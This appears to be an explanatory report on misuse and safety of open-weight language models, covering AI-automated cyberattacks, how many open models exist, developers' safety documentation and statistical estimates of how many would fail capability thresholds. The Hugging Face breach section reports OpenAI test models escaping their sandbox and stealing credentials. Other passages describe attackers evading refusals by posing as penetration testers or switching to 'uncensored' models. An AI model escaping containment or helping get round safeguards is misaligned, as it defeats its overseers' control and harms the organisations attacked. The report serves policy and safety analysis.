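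UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* describes tools that use familiar methods, trying weak passwords and abusing poorly protected connections between programs. The NCSC thinks the change is in speed, because weaknesses that might have gone unnoticed for years can now come to light in minutes. Since the methods are familiar, the agency still recommends basic security practices. Attacks like these need persistence more than skill, so a Gemma-class model might well manage some of them.

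One tool, ARTEX, appears in most of the official warnings. A GitHub user published it in July 2026 and took it down in October because so many criminals were using it, but copies still circulate. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* summarizes the FBI's November 13 notice about the tool. Attackers had used ARTEX since at least August, and some had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

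The FBI's notice also gives the best evidence linking the autumn attacks to particular open models. ARTEX has no model of its own, so each user connects one. On copies attackers controlled, Chinese models were the most common, and DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. The FBI attributes this to the models' abilities, low price and "lack of observable guardrails" when attackers presented the work as penetration testing. ARTEX also works with GLM, Kimi and the closed models Claude and GPT. Gemma isn't among the models the magazine lists.

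This is evidence about what ARTEX users generally prefer, not about which model carried out a given attack. In one campaign, attackers stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, but the published accounts don't link the theft to a model. After a compromise of a cloud backup service, attackers tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customer environments. International Business Times UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks* clarifies that these were not confirmed breaches, so Infosecurity Magazine's statement that the attackers gained access to the environments needs correcting.

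The attackers probably used closed models too. Amazon set up decoy systems and detected what it believed, with moderate confidence, were ARTEX agents searching for access keys to commercial AI models. The attackers used stolen keys to pay for further searches.

On December 5 the FBI warned that hackers were using AI tools, with limited human involvement, against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* adds that, according to the New York Times, officials increasingly suspected China-linked hackers of using ARTEX to break into US government systems. These included an unclassified CIA system and an FBI database of warrants and background checks. US agencies haven't publicly confirmed Chinese involvement, and China rejects the accusation. Even if the suspicion is right, it doesn't show which AI model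 the hackers used.

Open weights can make attacks easier even when the attackers don't download them. ARTEX connects to outside providers, so most of these attackers were probably paying for DeepSeek as a service, as the hacker in Zhuhai did. DeepSeek could have offered that service with a closed model, so the attacks might still have happened if it had kept its weights private. However, other companies can also host an open model, which helps keep its price down and lets a banned customer switch to another provider.

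The NCSC has also reported misuse that does depend on open weights. According to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, Russian hackers have been adapting and retraining open models for intelligence work instead of developing their own. The article names no models and describes no results. If the models are small enough to retrain cheaply, Gemma-class ones would be obvious candidates, but that is a guess.

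### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face. It stole credentials, moved through several internal systems over a weekend and reached a limited set of internal datasets. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) that it didn't know whether the attacker was using a jailbroken closed model or an unrestricted open one.

It turned out to be neither. Five days later, OpenAI said that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). If OpenAI hadn't come forward, many people would probably have remembered this as an attack with an open model.

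An open model did help with the investigation. The security team first gave the attack logs to closed models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and used it to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events. This took hours instead of the days the company would normally have expected, and the stolen credentials in the logs never left its systems.

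Supporters of open models emphasized this. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, an open letter, contrasts the closed models, which attacked and then failed to defend, with the open one, which helped. Clem Delangue's claim about fending off millions of attacks makes a similar point. Z.ai argued similarly when it announced GLM-5.3, calling for an "open shield" and offering to scan open-source projects for flaws. It also conceded that it can't control how people use or modify the published weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

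Henry Papadatos, who disputes Delangue's claim, draws the opposite lesson. The Next Web quotes his conclusion that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

The breach supports a narrower claim than Delangue's. Hugging Face says it used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack after its monitoring had detected it, so the model didn't stop anything. Developers of closed models could solve the problem of refusals by verifying defenders and giving them fewer restrictions, although a company would still have to send its stolen credentials to an outsider. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised having a capable model vetted and ready to run in-house before an attack.

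Few hospitals could follow that advice with a model as large as GLM-5.2. One reader asked under the disclosure whether Qwen 3.6 27B would be good enough for an organization with less hardware. The reader was told about a cheaper way to run GLM-5.2, which didn't answer the question. If a Gemma-class model can do this work, small models are useful for defense, though the Hugging Face case doesn't show this.

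### Why few reports are weak evidence of safety

In its 2024 report on Gemma 2, Google wrote that it had received no reports of malicious use of Gemma. There is no reason to doubt this, but it's hard to see who would have sent such a report. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* says the companies behind open models "have no idea how they're being used". Victims rarely know which model was used, because phishing emails written by different models look much the same.

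Investigators identified the models in the cases above largely because of an online connection or a mistake. LAMEHUG contacted Hugging Face, and the Zhuhai hacker's agent published its own logs. A careful attacker who runs Gemma offline leaves neither trace. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a researcher says such use has "zero visibility to any provider or defender".

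More of the existing evidence concerns closed models than open ones. Cisco Talos, a security research team, studied attackers by collecting the prompt logs that tools such as Claude Code and Codex leave on a computer. One attacker wanted to break into apps on the messaging service Telegram. When the first model refused, the attacker switched to an "uncensored" one, which complied, and the operation later copied a database of more than 1,300 users. Uncensored models are usually altered open ones, but Talos doesn't name this one, so readers can't attribute the case to a particular model.

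The absence of reports naming Gemma is weak evidence that criminals have not misused it. If investigators named the model in 2% of cases, with each case independent of the others, and criminals had misused Gemma 50 times, the chance of no report naming it would be 0.98^50, or about 36%. The 2% is invented, but the true figure for offline use could easily be lower.

Reports of misuse also lag behind a model's release. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B came out in November 2024, eight months before CERT-UA found LAMEHUG. Gemma 4 had been out for eight months by December 2026, so a lack of known cases would mean little even if detection were good.

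*Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* (Vicens, January 2026) reported that thousands of servers were running open models outside the big platforms' controls, and that researchers had found hundreds with their guardrails removed. Some of those servers may belong to criminals, but people also remove refusals for security research, for fiction or out of annoyance, so this doesn't prove that widespread misuse is going unseen.

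The lack of reports is stronger evidence about very large harms, because people would notice an engineered epidemic or a long power cut whichever model the attackers had used, and investigators would spend years looking for the cause. No such attack is known, which is fair evidence that the open models of 2024 and 2025 didn't make one easy. It is much weaker evidence about GLM-5.3, whose weights had been public for only about three months by December 2026.

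## How many open models have been released, tested and documented

The tests and attacks described so far involve a few dozen open models, while Hugging Face hosted 2.96 million public models in August 2026. That total includes altered copies, abandoned experiments and small models that can't write a sentence. The share of open models that would fail a safety test therefore depends heavily on which ones a researcher counts.

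### Three million uploads

The total comes from Hugging Face's August 14 report, as summarized in The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). Users had added about half a million models since the start of the year, or more than 2,000 a day. Many of these don't produce text. Özcan and colleagues put the number of text-generation models at more than 200,000 in July 2025. The whole site had around two million models at the time, the number covered by *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), so only about one in ten generated text.

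Many uploads are derivatives, which are models made from other models. Uploaders may fine-tune a model, merge two models, or only convert the weights into a format such as GGUF, which suits home computers. By August, people had published 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's, according to Hugging Face's report, as quoted by Constellation Research. Meta's models had about 58,000. Together these make up a tenth of everything on the site, and the total share of derivatives must be higher because other developers' models have them too.

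Even for one developer, the number of models depends on how they are counted. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag. Fortune (2026) reports that Alibaba, which develops Qwen, claims more than 300,000.

Nobody can give an exact share for all of Hugging Face, because researchers have to rely on what uploaders write. A tag can name the model an upload came from, but uploaders can leave it out. The site also has no single label for compressed models, so *Learning From the Best* (2026) searched names and tags for terms such as "gguf" and "4bit", then excluded names containing "unquantized". Comparing two models' weights is a more reliable way to tell whether they are related, but Casper and colleagues estimate that charting the whole site this way would take millions of comparisons.

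A conversion such as a compressed copy of Gemma 4 31B has nearly the same abilities as the original, so a capability test of the original is still informative. Its refusals may be less reliable, since Casper and colleagues list compression among the changes that can weaken a model's safety. A fine-tuned model needs its own test, because fine-tuning can add abilities as well as remove refusals.

Most of this copying happens outside the original developer's control. The AI Wire reports that Qwen published only 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of its models. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026), an AI-written analysis, estimates that copies on other people's accounts made up 38% of Qwen's downloads in September and 70% of downloads for Mistral, a French developer. If these estimates are roughly right, much of the supply would remain available after a developer deleted its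 own page.

Hugging Face found that models uploaded by people and groups without a company or institution behind them accounted for 39% of all downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. Rules that require companies to test their models would miss many of these uploaders.

### Versions without safeguards

The *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes "numerous" open models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards or perform specific harmful tasks. Casper and colleagues estimate that there are thousands, which is the closest thing to a count.

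Five thousand altered models would be about 2.5% of the text generators on Hugging Face in mid-2025. That share is a poor measure of the risk, because an attacker needs only one altered copy of a capable model. A more useful measure would be how many of the strongest open models have a working version without refusals, and how soon after release that version appeared.

The number is probably too low. It includes only models whose uploaders meant to disable the safeguards, but ordinary fine-tuning can also remove refusals by accident, as FAR.AI's experiment with Llama 3.1 8B showed. So some of the hundreds of thousands of harmless-looking derivatives must comply with dangerous requests without anyone having noticed. Hugging Face can remove models that break its rules, but Casper and colleagues note that sites of its size struggle to find them reliably.

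### The much smaller set of original models

The best count of original language models comes from *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks about 1,500 "mainline" models that developers such as Alibaba, Meta, Google and DeepSeek have released since ChatGPT. It includes only models that take in text and produce text. This excludes image generators and embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a computer can search or compare it.

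Even 1,500 overstates the number of separate models a safety tester would need to examine. The Qwen3 family alone has 66 members, and developers often publish the same model before and after training it as an assistant, or at several levels of compression.

Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, runs a more selective list, the *Artifacts Hub*. Its editors pick the releases they think matter, and by early September 2026 they had listed 817 models from 270 organizations. The list isn't limited to language models. One recent entry, Google's TimesFM, forecasts series of numbers such as sales.

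| What is counted | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|
| All public models on Hugging Face | 2.96 million | August 2026 |
| Text-generation models on Hugging Face | Over 200,000 | July 2025 |
| Mainline language models, by Lambert and Brand's count | About 1,500 | Spring 2026 |
| Notable open models of all kinds, by Interconnects' count | 817 | September 2026 |

Mainline models make up about 1,500 of the three million uploads, or one in 2,000. A finding that "most open models" are safe or unsafe could therefore be true of uploads as a whole but not of the mainline models.

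Few of the organizations behind these models have published a safety policy like Google's or OpenAI's. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies with one in November 2025. Some of the 12, such as Anthropic, sell closed models, and even if all of them released open models, they would be only about 4% of the 270 organizations on Interconnects' list. Many of the other organizations make models too weak or too specialised to need a policy on severe harm, so the 4% doesn't show how many should have one.

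### Most downloads are of small models

Lambert and Brand sort their models into seven size classes and list the ten most downloaded in each, as of May 23, 2026. Adding up those downloads gives a rough picture of which sizes people use:

| Parameters | Downloads of the top ten, in millions | Share of all seven lists | Most downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 299 | 13% | Qwen3-0.6B |
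| 1 to 5 billion | 844 | 36% | Qwen3-VL-2B |
| 7 to 9 billion | 650 | 28% | Llama 3.1 8B |
| 10 to 50 billion | 276 | 12% | gpt-oss-20b |
| 50 to 100 billion | 87 | 4% | Llama 3.1 70B |
| 100 to 250 billion | 78 | 3% | gpt-oss-120b |
| Over 250 billion | 119 | 5% | DeepSeek-R1 |

Models with under 50 billion parameters account for about 88% of these downloads, and models with under 10 billion account for about three quarters. Lambert and Brand also found that models under 10 billion account for about 75% of downloads across all the models they track. A typical downloaded language model is therefore much smaller than Gemma 4 31B. Seven weeks after release, no Gemma 4 model had appeared on any of the lists. The most downloaded Gemma was the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3, with 36.5 million downloads.

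Across all of Hugging Face, the median downloaded model in 2025 was smaller still, at 406 million parameters, though a few very large models had raised the mean to 20.8 billion. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* found that the most popular model in a July 2026 snapshot was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, with 255 million downloads. It is a small embedding model and can't write answers to questions.

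Downloads are also highly concentrated. According to The AI Wire, 1.5% of the models account for 99.2% of downloads, while 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 downloads each. Hugging Face's March report put that last share at only about half. New uploads can't explain the difference, since the share would have risen only to about 60% even if none of the half million new models had reached 200 downloads, so the two reports presumably counted downloads differently. Lambert (2026) writes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that most new language models are increasingly unlikely to be tried even once.

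The 200 most downloaded models account for nearly half of all downloads, so a researcher with limited time could cover much of what people use by testing the text generators among them.

Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model. Hugging Face counts requests for a model's files, so automated software tests can inflate the count by requesting the same small model thousands of times. A company that downloads a large model once can serve it to millions of customers. Lambert and Brand give the example of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters. Within about a month of its release, it handled 27% of the text that open models processed on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, but its downloads didn't rise to match.

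Download counts are an even worse measure of danger. GLM-5.3 can build exploits for a modern browser, but it had only about 410,000 downloads soon after its weights were released, a tiny fraction of the embedding model's monthly total. A survey weighted by downloads would give it almost no influence.

### The most popular models have little in common

Popular language models also vary widely. Özcan and colleagues looked at the ten most downloaded text generators in July 2025 and found that the largest had about 400 times as many parameters as the smallest. Half were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old.

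Their developers also had different aims. One small model seemed meant to achieve good performance at low cost, while another came from a company that wants to build artificial general intelligence. A third company's stated mission was to make the most advanced models open to everyone. Özcan and colleagues conclude that policymakers shouldn't treat such models as a single group. Size is an imperfect guide to ability, but a 400-fold difference in size is too large to ignore, and an average failure rate for those ten models wouldn't describe any of them well.

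### How to survey open models

Estimating a failure rate requires a sampling frame, the list from which models are chosen. Hugging Face is the obvious one, but it misses models that developers publish only on other sites, such as China's ModelScope. The list grows by thousands of models a day, so a survey also needs a cutoff date.

The researcher must next decide which models to include. A hundred models chosen at random from Hugging Face would include about 86 with fewer than 200 downloads and perhaps ten text generators. A hundred chosen by popularity would over-represent small, old models, and a hundred chosen by benchmark score would over-represent the leading open models. Each sample could be useful for a different question. The researcher must also decide whether to count 66 versions of Qwen3 separately or as one model.

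The researcher can then read what developers have published or test the models directly. Hugging Face's standard records list a model's name, task, downloads, date and tags, but have no standard field for safety tests. Reading the documentation takes little effort, but it shows only what developers disclose. Direct tests measure what a model can do, though the experiments on modified models showed that the results depend on how hard the testers try. Casper and colleagues add that no existing toolkit covers all the ways to modify a model, and that testing thousands of models this way would take a lot of computing power.

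People also have to grade the results. For *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), four annotators in the United States, Serbia and Egypt answered a fixed list of questions about each model, such as whether it was derived from another model and whether its training data was public. They checked papers and code when the model's page wasn't enough. Fixed questions make grading easier to check because a second person can grade the same model and compare answers.

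How a researcher treats missing information can change the result more than anything else. Suppose one developer in ten reports running a certain test and the other nine don't mention it. Counting silence as "not done" gives a testing rate of 10%, while leaving out the nine gives 100%. Neither figure accounts for developers who ran the test without reporting it.

### What ten developers reported

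That example matches a real survey by Casper and colleagues, the closest thing to a systematic check of how open-model developers document safety. On October 15, 2025, they identified the ten most downloaded organizations on Hugging Face that had released a general-purpose text model that year, and chose the most downloaded model from each. If a developer documented a family of models together, the survey covered the whole family.

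They then checked the technical reports and model cards for five kinds of safeguard that still work, at least in principle, when people can download the weights. The table shows the results for two of them. "Modified-model test" means a worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

| Model family | Developer | Safety-focused selection of training data | Modified-model test |
|---|---|---|---|
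| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 1 to 3 sentences | No mention |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | No mention | No mention |
| Gemma 3 | Google | 1 to 3 sentences | No mention |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | A paragraph | A separate paper |
| Nemotron Nano | Nvidia | A paragraph | No mention |
| Granite 3.3 | IBM | A whole section | No mention |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | A paragraph | No mention |
| EXAONE Deep | LG AI Research | No mention | No mention |
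| LLaDA-8B | GSAI-ML | No mention | No mention |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | No mention | No mention |

None of the ten mentioned the other three safeguards: training a model to resist modification, releasing it in stages, and tracing it and its copies after release.

Six of the ten reported selecting training data for safety, and one reported testing a modified model. Six may be too high, because some of those passages describe the later stages of training, when filtering can't remove what a model has already learnt.

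The grades measure how much a developer wrote about a safeguard, not how well the safeguard works. Casper and colleagues say that "no mention" doesn't mean a developer did nothing, and that they didn't intend the table as a scorecard. They also left out safeguards that users can switch off. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have published separate filter models that detect harmful requests. These can help a company run a safe service but won't stop someone who wants harmful answers.

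The survey also does not cover ordinary tests of dangerous capabilities. According to its own report, Google had tested Gemma 3's knowledge of weapons, but this did not count in the survey because Google tested the model as released. The survey is therefore a demanding version of the process standard, and a developer can do badly on it even after running some useful tests.

The sample leaves out Meta and Mistral, both well-known open developers, and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. It also counts each developer once, so LLaDA-8B has the same weight as Qwen3, whose developer has had nearly half of all the downloads that Lambert and Brand track.

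Casper and colleagues also looked at six image and video generators, most of which other researchers had linked to deepfakes. The developers of FLUX and Wan briefly mentioned selecting data for safety, but none of the six models' developers mentioned any of the other safeguards. This is more worrying than a small text model's developer not mentioning safeguards, because open image models are known to have been used to make child abuse material.

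An earlier review by Dombrowski and colleagues partly fills the gap left by Meta. In July 2025, they looked for published tests from three developers:

- Meta said it had assessed its Llama models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but gave neither the methods nor the results.
- Alibaba reported a short safety test of Qwen 2.5, which found that the model seldom complied with requests about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy.
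- DeepSeek reported no safety tests for R1 or its other models.

As far as Dombrowski and colleagues could tell, neither Meta nor Alibaba had tried to remove the safeguards first. Three developers are a small sample, but their models account for about three quarters of the downloads in Lambert and Brand's data up to March 2026.

Both reviews are more than a year old, and developers may have improved since then. Z.ai reported nothing for GLM-4.5 but later co-wrote the framework that calls for worst-case tests.

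### An undocumented model may still be harmless

Failing the process standard isn't evidence that a model is dangerous. Of the ten families, OpenAI's gpt-oss has the most thorough testing, but it was also among the most capable open models of its time in biology. LLaDA-8B has no reported safeguards, but it is a small research model whose developers would have had little reason to fear that it could help with a weapon.

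Developers of capable models have more reason and more money to test them, so good documentation can be a sign that a model deserves attention. Most models in a count of undocumented models would be small fine-tuned versions that nobody has tested because nobody expected them to matter.

Missing documentation is more serious for a model near a capability threshold, because outsiders then need either the developer's results or their own tests. The British and American institutes have run such tests on a few leading open models, a tiny fraction of the 1,500. Nobody appears to have tested a representative sample of open language models for dangerous capabilities, with or without their safeguards.

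### Surveys of biological tools

Researchers have come closer to a true failure rate for specialised biology models, which predict protein shapes or design genetic sequences. In 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published an index of these tools. They assessed 57 leading ones and put 13 (23%) in the group of greatest concern for misuse. Eight of the 13 were fully open.

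Epoch AI looked for safeguards in 375 biology models and found them in about 3%, or roughly 11 models.

The 23% figure is close to an absolute standard because it concerns what a tool could contribute to misuse. It covers only leading tools, so the share among all biology models is probably lower. The 3% figure is closer to a process standard, and most of the models without safeguards may not need any.

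Neither figure applies to chat models such as Gemma. A protein-design tool usually takes sequences or structures as input and produces more of them, so the user has to know what to enter and how to use the output. Such a tool may greatly help a trained biologist but be useless to a novice, and OpenAI's biology threshold is mainly about novices. A chat model can explain a procedure to a novice but may be much worse at designing a protein.

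Chat models and biology tools also have different safeguards. Most chat models have at least some training to refuse harmful requests, so a survey that counted refusals as a safeguard would find safeguards in far more than 3% of them. Most biology tools don't converse and have nothing comparable, so their developers rely on measures such as leaving dangerous viruses out of the training data.

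## Estimating the share of open models that would fail

No published study appears to measure what share of released open models would fail a test of dangerous capabilities. Such a study would need a representative sample, the same tests for every model and an agreed pass mark. A rough estimate is still possible because Epoch AI scores many open models on one scale, and some developers of closed models have said which of their own models needed extra protection.

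This estimate is only an illustration. It assumes that an open model fails if it has the same general score as a closed model that its developer thought needed protection against misuse. Neither Epoch AI nor the developers have proposed using the scores this way. The estimated share that would fail ranges from well under 1% to 100%, depending mostly on which models one counts.

### Which models to count

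The main count uses the table that Epoch AI published in May 2026. The table has scores for 83 models labelled as open-weight, counting each model once even if Epoch tested it at several settings. Of these, 45 are Gemma-class by size and 38 are larger.

This list covers models that interested benchmark researchers, so it leaves out nearly all the hobbyists' fine-tunes and compressed copies that fill Hugging Face. Most of the listed models are also old, with 60 of the 83 released in 2023 or 2024.

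Four models have no label but belong, or nearly belong, in the count. They are GLM-5.1, a small model called INTELLECT-1, and two Qwen 3.5 models that Epoch scored in the versions Alibaba hosts. The main count leaves them out, but cases where including them would change the answer are noted in the text.

### Where to set the pass mark

Claude Opus 4 is the natural starting point for biology. Anthropic released it in May 2025 with stronger protections than its earlier models because the company could no longer rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. Opus 4 scores 143.4 in Epoch's May table.

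OpenAI's first equivalent was ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, which isn't in the table. OpenAI had judged o3, which scores 147.3, to be below its High level in biology, and it treated GPT-5, which scores 150.0, as High, so OpenAI's mark must lie between those two scores. I use GPT-5's score as the second pass mark because it is the more lenient choice.

The two companies disagree. Anthropic gave Opus 4 extra protection, while OpenAI did not rate o3 as High even though it scored four points higher. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had also exceeded Opus 4's score two months before Opus 4 came out, so the lower mark reflects Anthropic's caution as well as the model's ability.

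In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High for hacking. It scores 155.9. Claude Mythos Preview would be a more lenient threshold, but it has no score in the May table. Zhang notes that Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability.

Under all three marks, a model fails if danger could not be ruled out. The shares below should be lower if failing a model required proof of danger.

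The marks and the models' scores also have to come from the same version of the index. In the version Epoch AI published in October 2025, Opus 4 scored 138.3. Using that number with the May 2026 scores would raise the count of failing models from 9 to 18.

### The count

Nine of the 83 open models score at least as high as Claude Opus 4:

| Open model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 |
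| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | February 2026 | 147.4 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 146.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 145.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 145.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | September 2025 | 145.2 |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 144.6 |

Only Kimi K2.6 reaches GPT-5's score, and none reaches GPT-5.3-Codex's. The next table gives the share of each population that would fail. Its first four rows are counts from Epoch's table, and the last three are extrapolations.

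| Population | Opus 4 mark (143.4) | GPT-5 mark (150.0) | GPT-5.3-Codex mark (155.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 83 scored open models | 11% | 1% | 0% |
| The 38 above Gemma's size class | 24% | 3% | 0% |
| The 45 Gemma-class models | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The 4 released in 2026 | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| About 1,500 original language models | 1% to 4% | 0.1% to 0.3% | None known |
| Language models weighted by downloads | At most 8% | At most 5% | None known |
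| All uploads to Hugging Face | 0.1% to 0.4% | Under 0.1% | None known |

Adding the four unlabelled models would raise the share from 11% to 14% (12 of 87 models). The Gemma-class row would go from 0% to 2%, because the smaller of the two Qwen models has 35 billion parameters and scores 144.9.

The estimate for original models starts from those 12, which make up 0.8% of about 1,500. The true number must be higher, because Epoch's table lists several recent open models without scores and developers often publish a strong model in more than one version. If the true number is five times as high, the share is 4%. For GPT-5's mark, the range assumes one to five models.

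All nine models have more than 100 billion parameters, and models of that size received about 8% of the downloads in Lambert and Brand's lists. Those above 250 billion, such as Kimi K2.6, received about 5%. These figures are upper bounds because they include downloads of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, which score below Opus 4. Small models that score close to Opus 4 could raise the share if they become popular.

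The last row assumes that one upload in ten generates text and that these models fail as often as the originals do. That failure rate is probably too high, since most derivatives are made from small models. But even 0.1% of three million uploads would be about 3,000 models.

The first number in the table is also less exact than it looks. Epoch's uncertainty range for Opus 4's score is 140.4 to 150.4. If the mark were at the bottom of that range, 14 of the 83 models would fail, and if it were at the top, only one would. The real uncertainty is somewhat smaller, because whatever shifts Opus 4's score tends to shift the other models' scores too.

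The estimates above use an absolute standard. A simple marginal standard would fail a model only if it was also the strongest open model in the table when it came out. Only four of the nine were, or 5% of the 83: Qwen3-235B Thinking, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K2.6. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the previous best by less than a point.

The result is nearly the opposite under a process standard. Most developers would fail if they were required to test a modified model, because nine of the ten that Casper and colleagues surveyed reported no such test.

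### Where Gemma 4 31B falls

Gemma 4 31B appears in Epoch's table without a score, and it was still unscored in Epoch AI's June version. Its position has to come from another index. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 39 points, between three models that do have Epoch scores and one that is close:

| Model | Artificial Analysis, April 2026 | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 42 | 147.4 |
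| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42 | 146.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | 42 | 144.6 |
| **Gemma 4 31B** | **39** | **About 145 (estimate)** |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 37 | 144.9 (hosted version) |

An Epoch score of about 145 would put Gemma 4 31B just above Claude Opus 4, so it would narrowly fail by the strictest mark and clearly pass by the other two. But a lead of one or two points is well inside the margin of error. The two indexes also agree only loosely, since the three models with 42 points on the other index have Epoch scores that differ by almost three points.

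A general score probably also overstates small models' ability in biology, because they can store fewer obscure facts. These numbers support little more than a rating of "borderline on the most cautious mark."

Older Gemma models score well below Opus 4. In the May table, Gemma 3 27B scores 131.1 and Gemma 2 27B scores 122.5. Epoch AI's more recent page, *Gemma 3 27B*, puts that model at 128, which ranks 163rd of 242 open and closed models, down from 20th of 97 when it came out in March 2025. In one generation, then, the largest Gemma went from about 12 points below Opus 4 to roughly level with it.

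### Correcting for an imperfect test

A general index is a proxy for the tests that would matter, and it will misclassify some models. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an inexpensive, error-prone test, and their correction also works here.

It needs two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of truly dangerous models that the index flags, and specificity is the share of truly safe models that it clears. If the true share of dangerous models is p, the index flags some of them correctly and some safe ones by mistake:

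observed share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives:

p = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the index catches 80% of the dangerous models and clears 95% of the safe ones. The observed share is 9 out of 83, or 0.108, so

p = (0.108 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.058 / 0.75 = 0.078

About 8% of the models would be dangerous, which is six or seven of the 83. The index would catch five of them, miss one or two, and wrongly flag about four safe models.

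Nobody has measured the sensitivity or specificity of Epoch's index for biology or hacking, so 80% and 95% are invented. Other plausible values give very different answers:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True share | Models out of 83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 18% | 15 |
| 80% | 100% | 14% | 11 |
| 80% | 95% | 8% | 6 |
| 80% | 90% | 1% | 1 |

Specificity matters most because there are many more safe models than dangerous ones. If the index wrongly flags a tenth of the safe models, those errors alone account for nearly all nine flagged models. If the assumed specificity is below about 89%, the formula gives a negative share, so the assumption can't be right.

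The errors probably run in different directions for biology and hacking. In biology, the index may flag too many models, for two reasons. If o3, at 147.3, is acceptable, as OpenAI judged, then six of the nine flagged models may be acceptable too. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, a limitation that Epoch acknowledges.

The index clearly misses some models that would fail on hacking. Epoch AI's June table gives GLM-5.2 a score of 152.7, three points below GPT-5.3-Codex, so it would pass the hacking mark. But the two models did about equally well when AISI tested them on short hacking tasks. GLM-5.3 then scored higher on Epoch's separate hacking index than GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released a month after GPT-5.3-Codex. The zeros in the hacking column were therefore already doubtful in June and out of date by the end of August.

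The formula can't correct those zeros, because if the index flags no models, the corrected share is zero or negative whatever the sensitivity. Finding dangerous models that a general index misses requires a hacking test.

### What a run of clean tests can show

Suppose an evaluator picks 20 open models at random, tests each one properly and finds nothing dangerous. The true share could still be well above zero. If it is p, the chance that all n models pass is (1 − p)^n. The largest share that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

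(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 20 models, the upper limit is 3/20, or 15% (the exact figure is 13.9%). At that limit, more than 200 of 1,500 original models could be dangerous. Lowering the limit to 1% would require testing 300 models with no failures, and lowering it to 0.1% would require 3,000, twice as many original models as exist.

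The rule requires a random sample, but the 45 Gemma-class models in Epoch's table are mostly old. Of these, 43 date from 2023 or 2024, and none from 2026, so they provide very little evidence about the models people are downloading now. None of the 45 reaches the Opus 4 mark, so the rule would limit the share to 3/45, or about 7%. But the one Gemma-class model from 2026 that Epoch did score, under its hosted name, is above the mark.

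Testing only the strongest models can overstate the share of all open models that would fail. Suppose 15 of the 1,500 original models are dangerous, and an institute tests the 20 most capable and finds all 15. Three quarters of the tested models fail, although the true share is 1%. A reader who assumed that other open models were similar would overestimate the share by a factor of 75. The British and American institutes are right to choose models in roughly this way, but their results aren't a representative survey of open models.

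If the strongest models all pass, the 3/n rule gives too high an upper limit on the share of models that would fail. Passes from the 20 most capable models are much stronger evidence than passes from 20 random ones, because the remaining models are weaker. Google's argument about Gemini and Gemma uses the same reasoning and has the same gap, since testing only the most capable models would miss a mid-ranking model that somebody has trained specifically for hacking.

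Tests of 20 models from four families aren't independent, because models in the same family share training data and methods. If all the models in a family pass or fail together, the evaluator has only four independent results, and the upper limit on the share that would fail is 53% instead of 14%.

A better survey would combine both approaches by testing the 50 strongest original models and a random 100 of the remaining 1,450. If 12 of the strongest failed and none of the random ones did, the best estimate would be 12 out of 1,500, or 0.8%. By the 3/n rule, up to 3% of the 1,450 could still fail, which is about 44 more models, so the upper limit would be just under 4%. Running 150 tests would be a lot of work but feasible for a government institute. Most of the random models would be small and quick to test.

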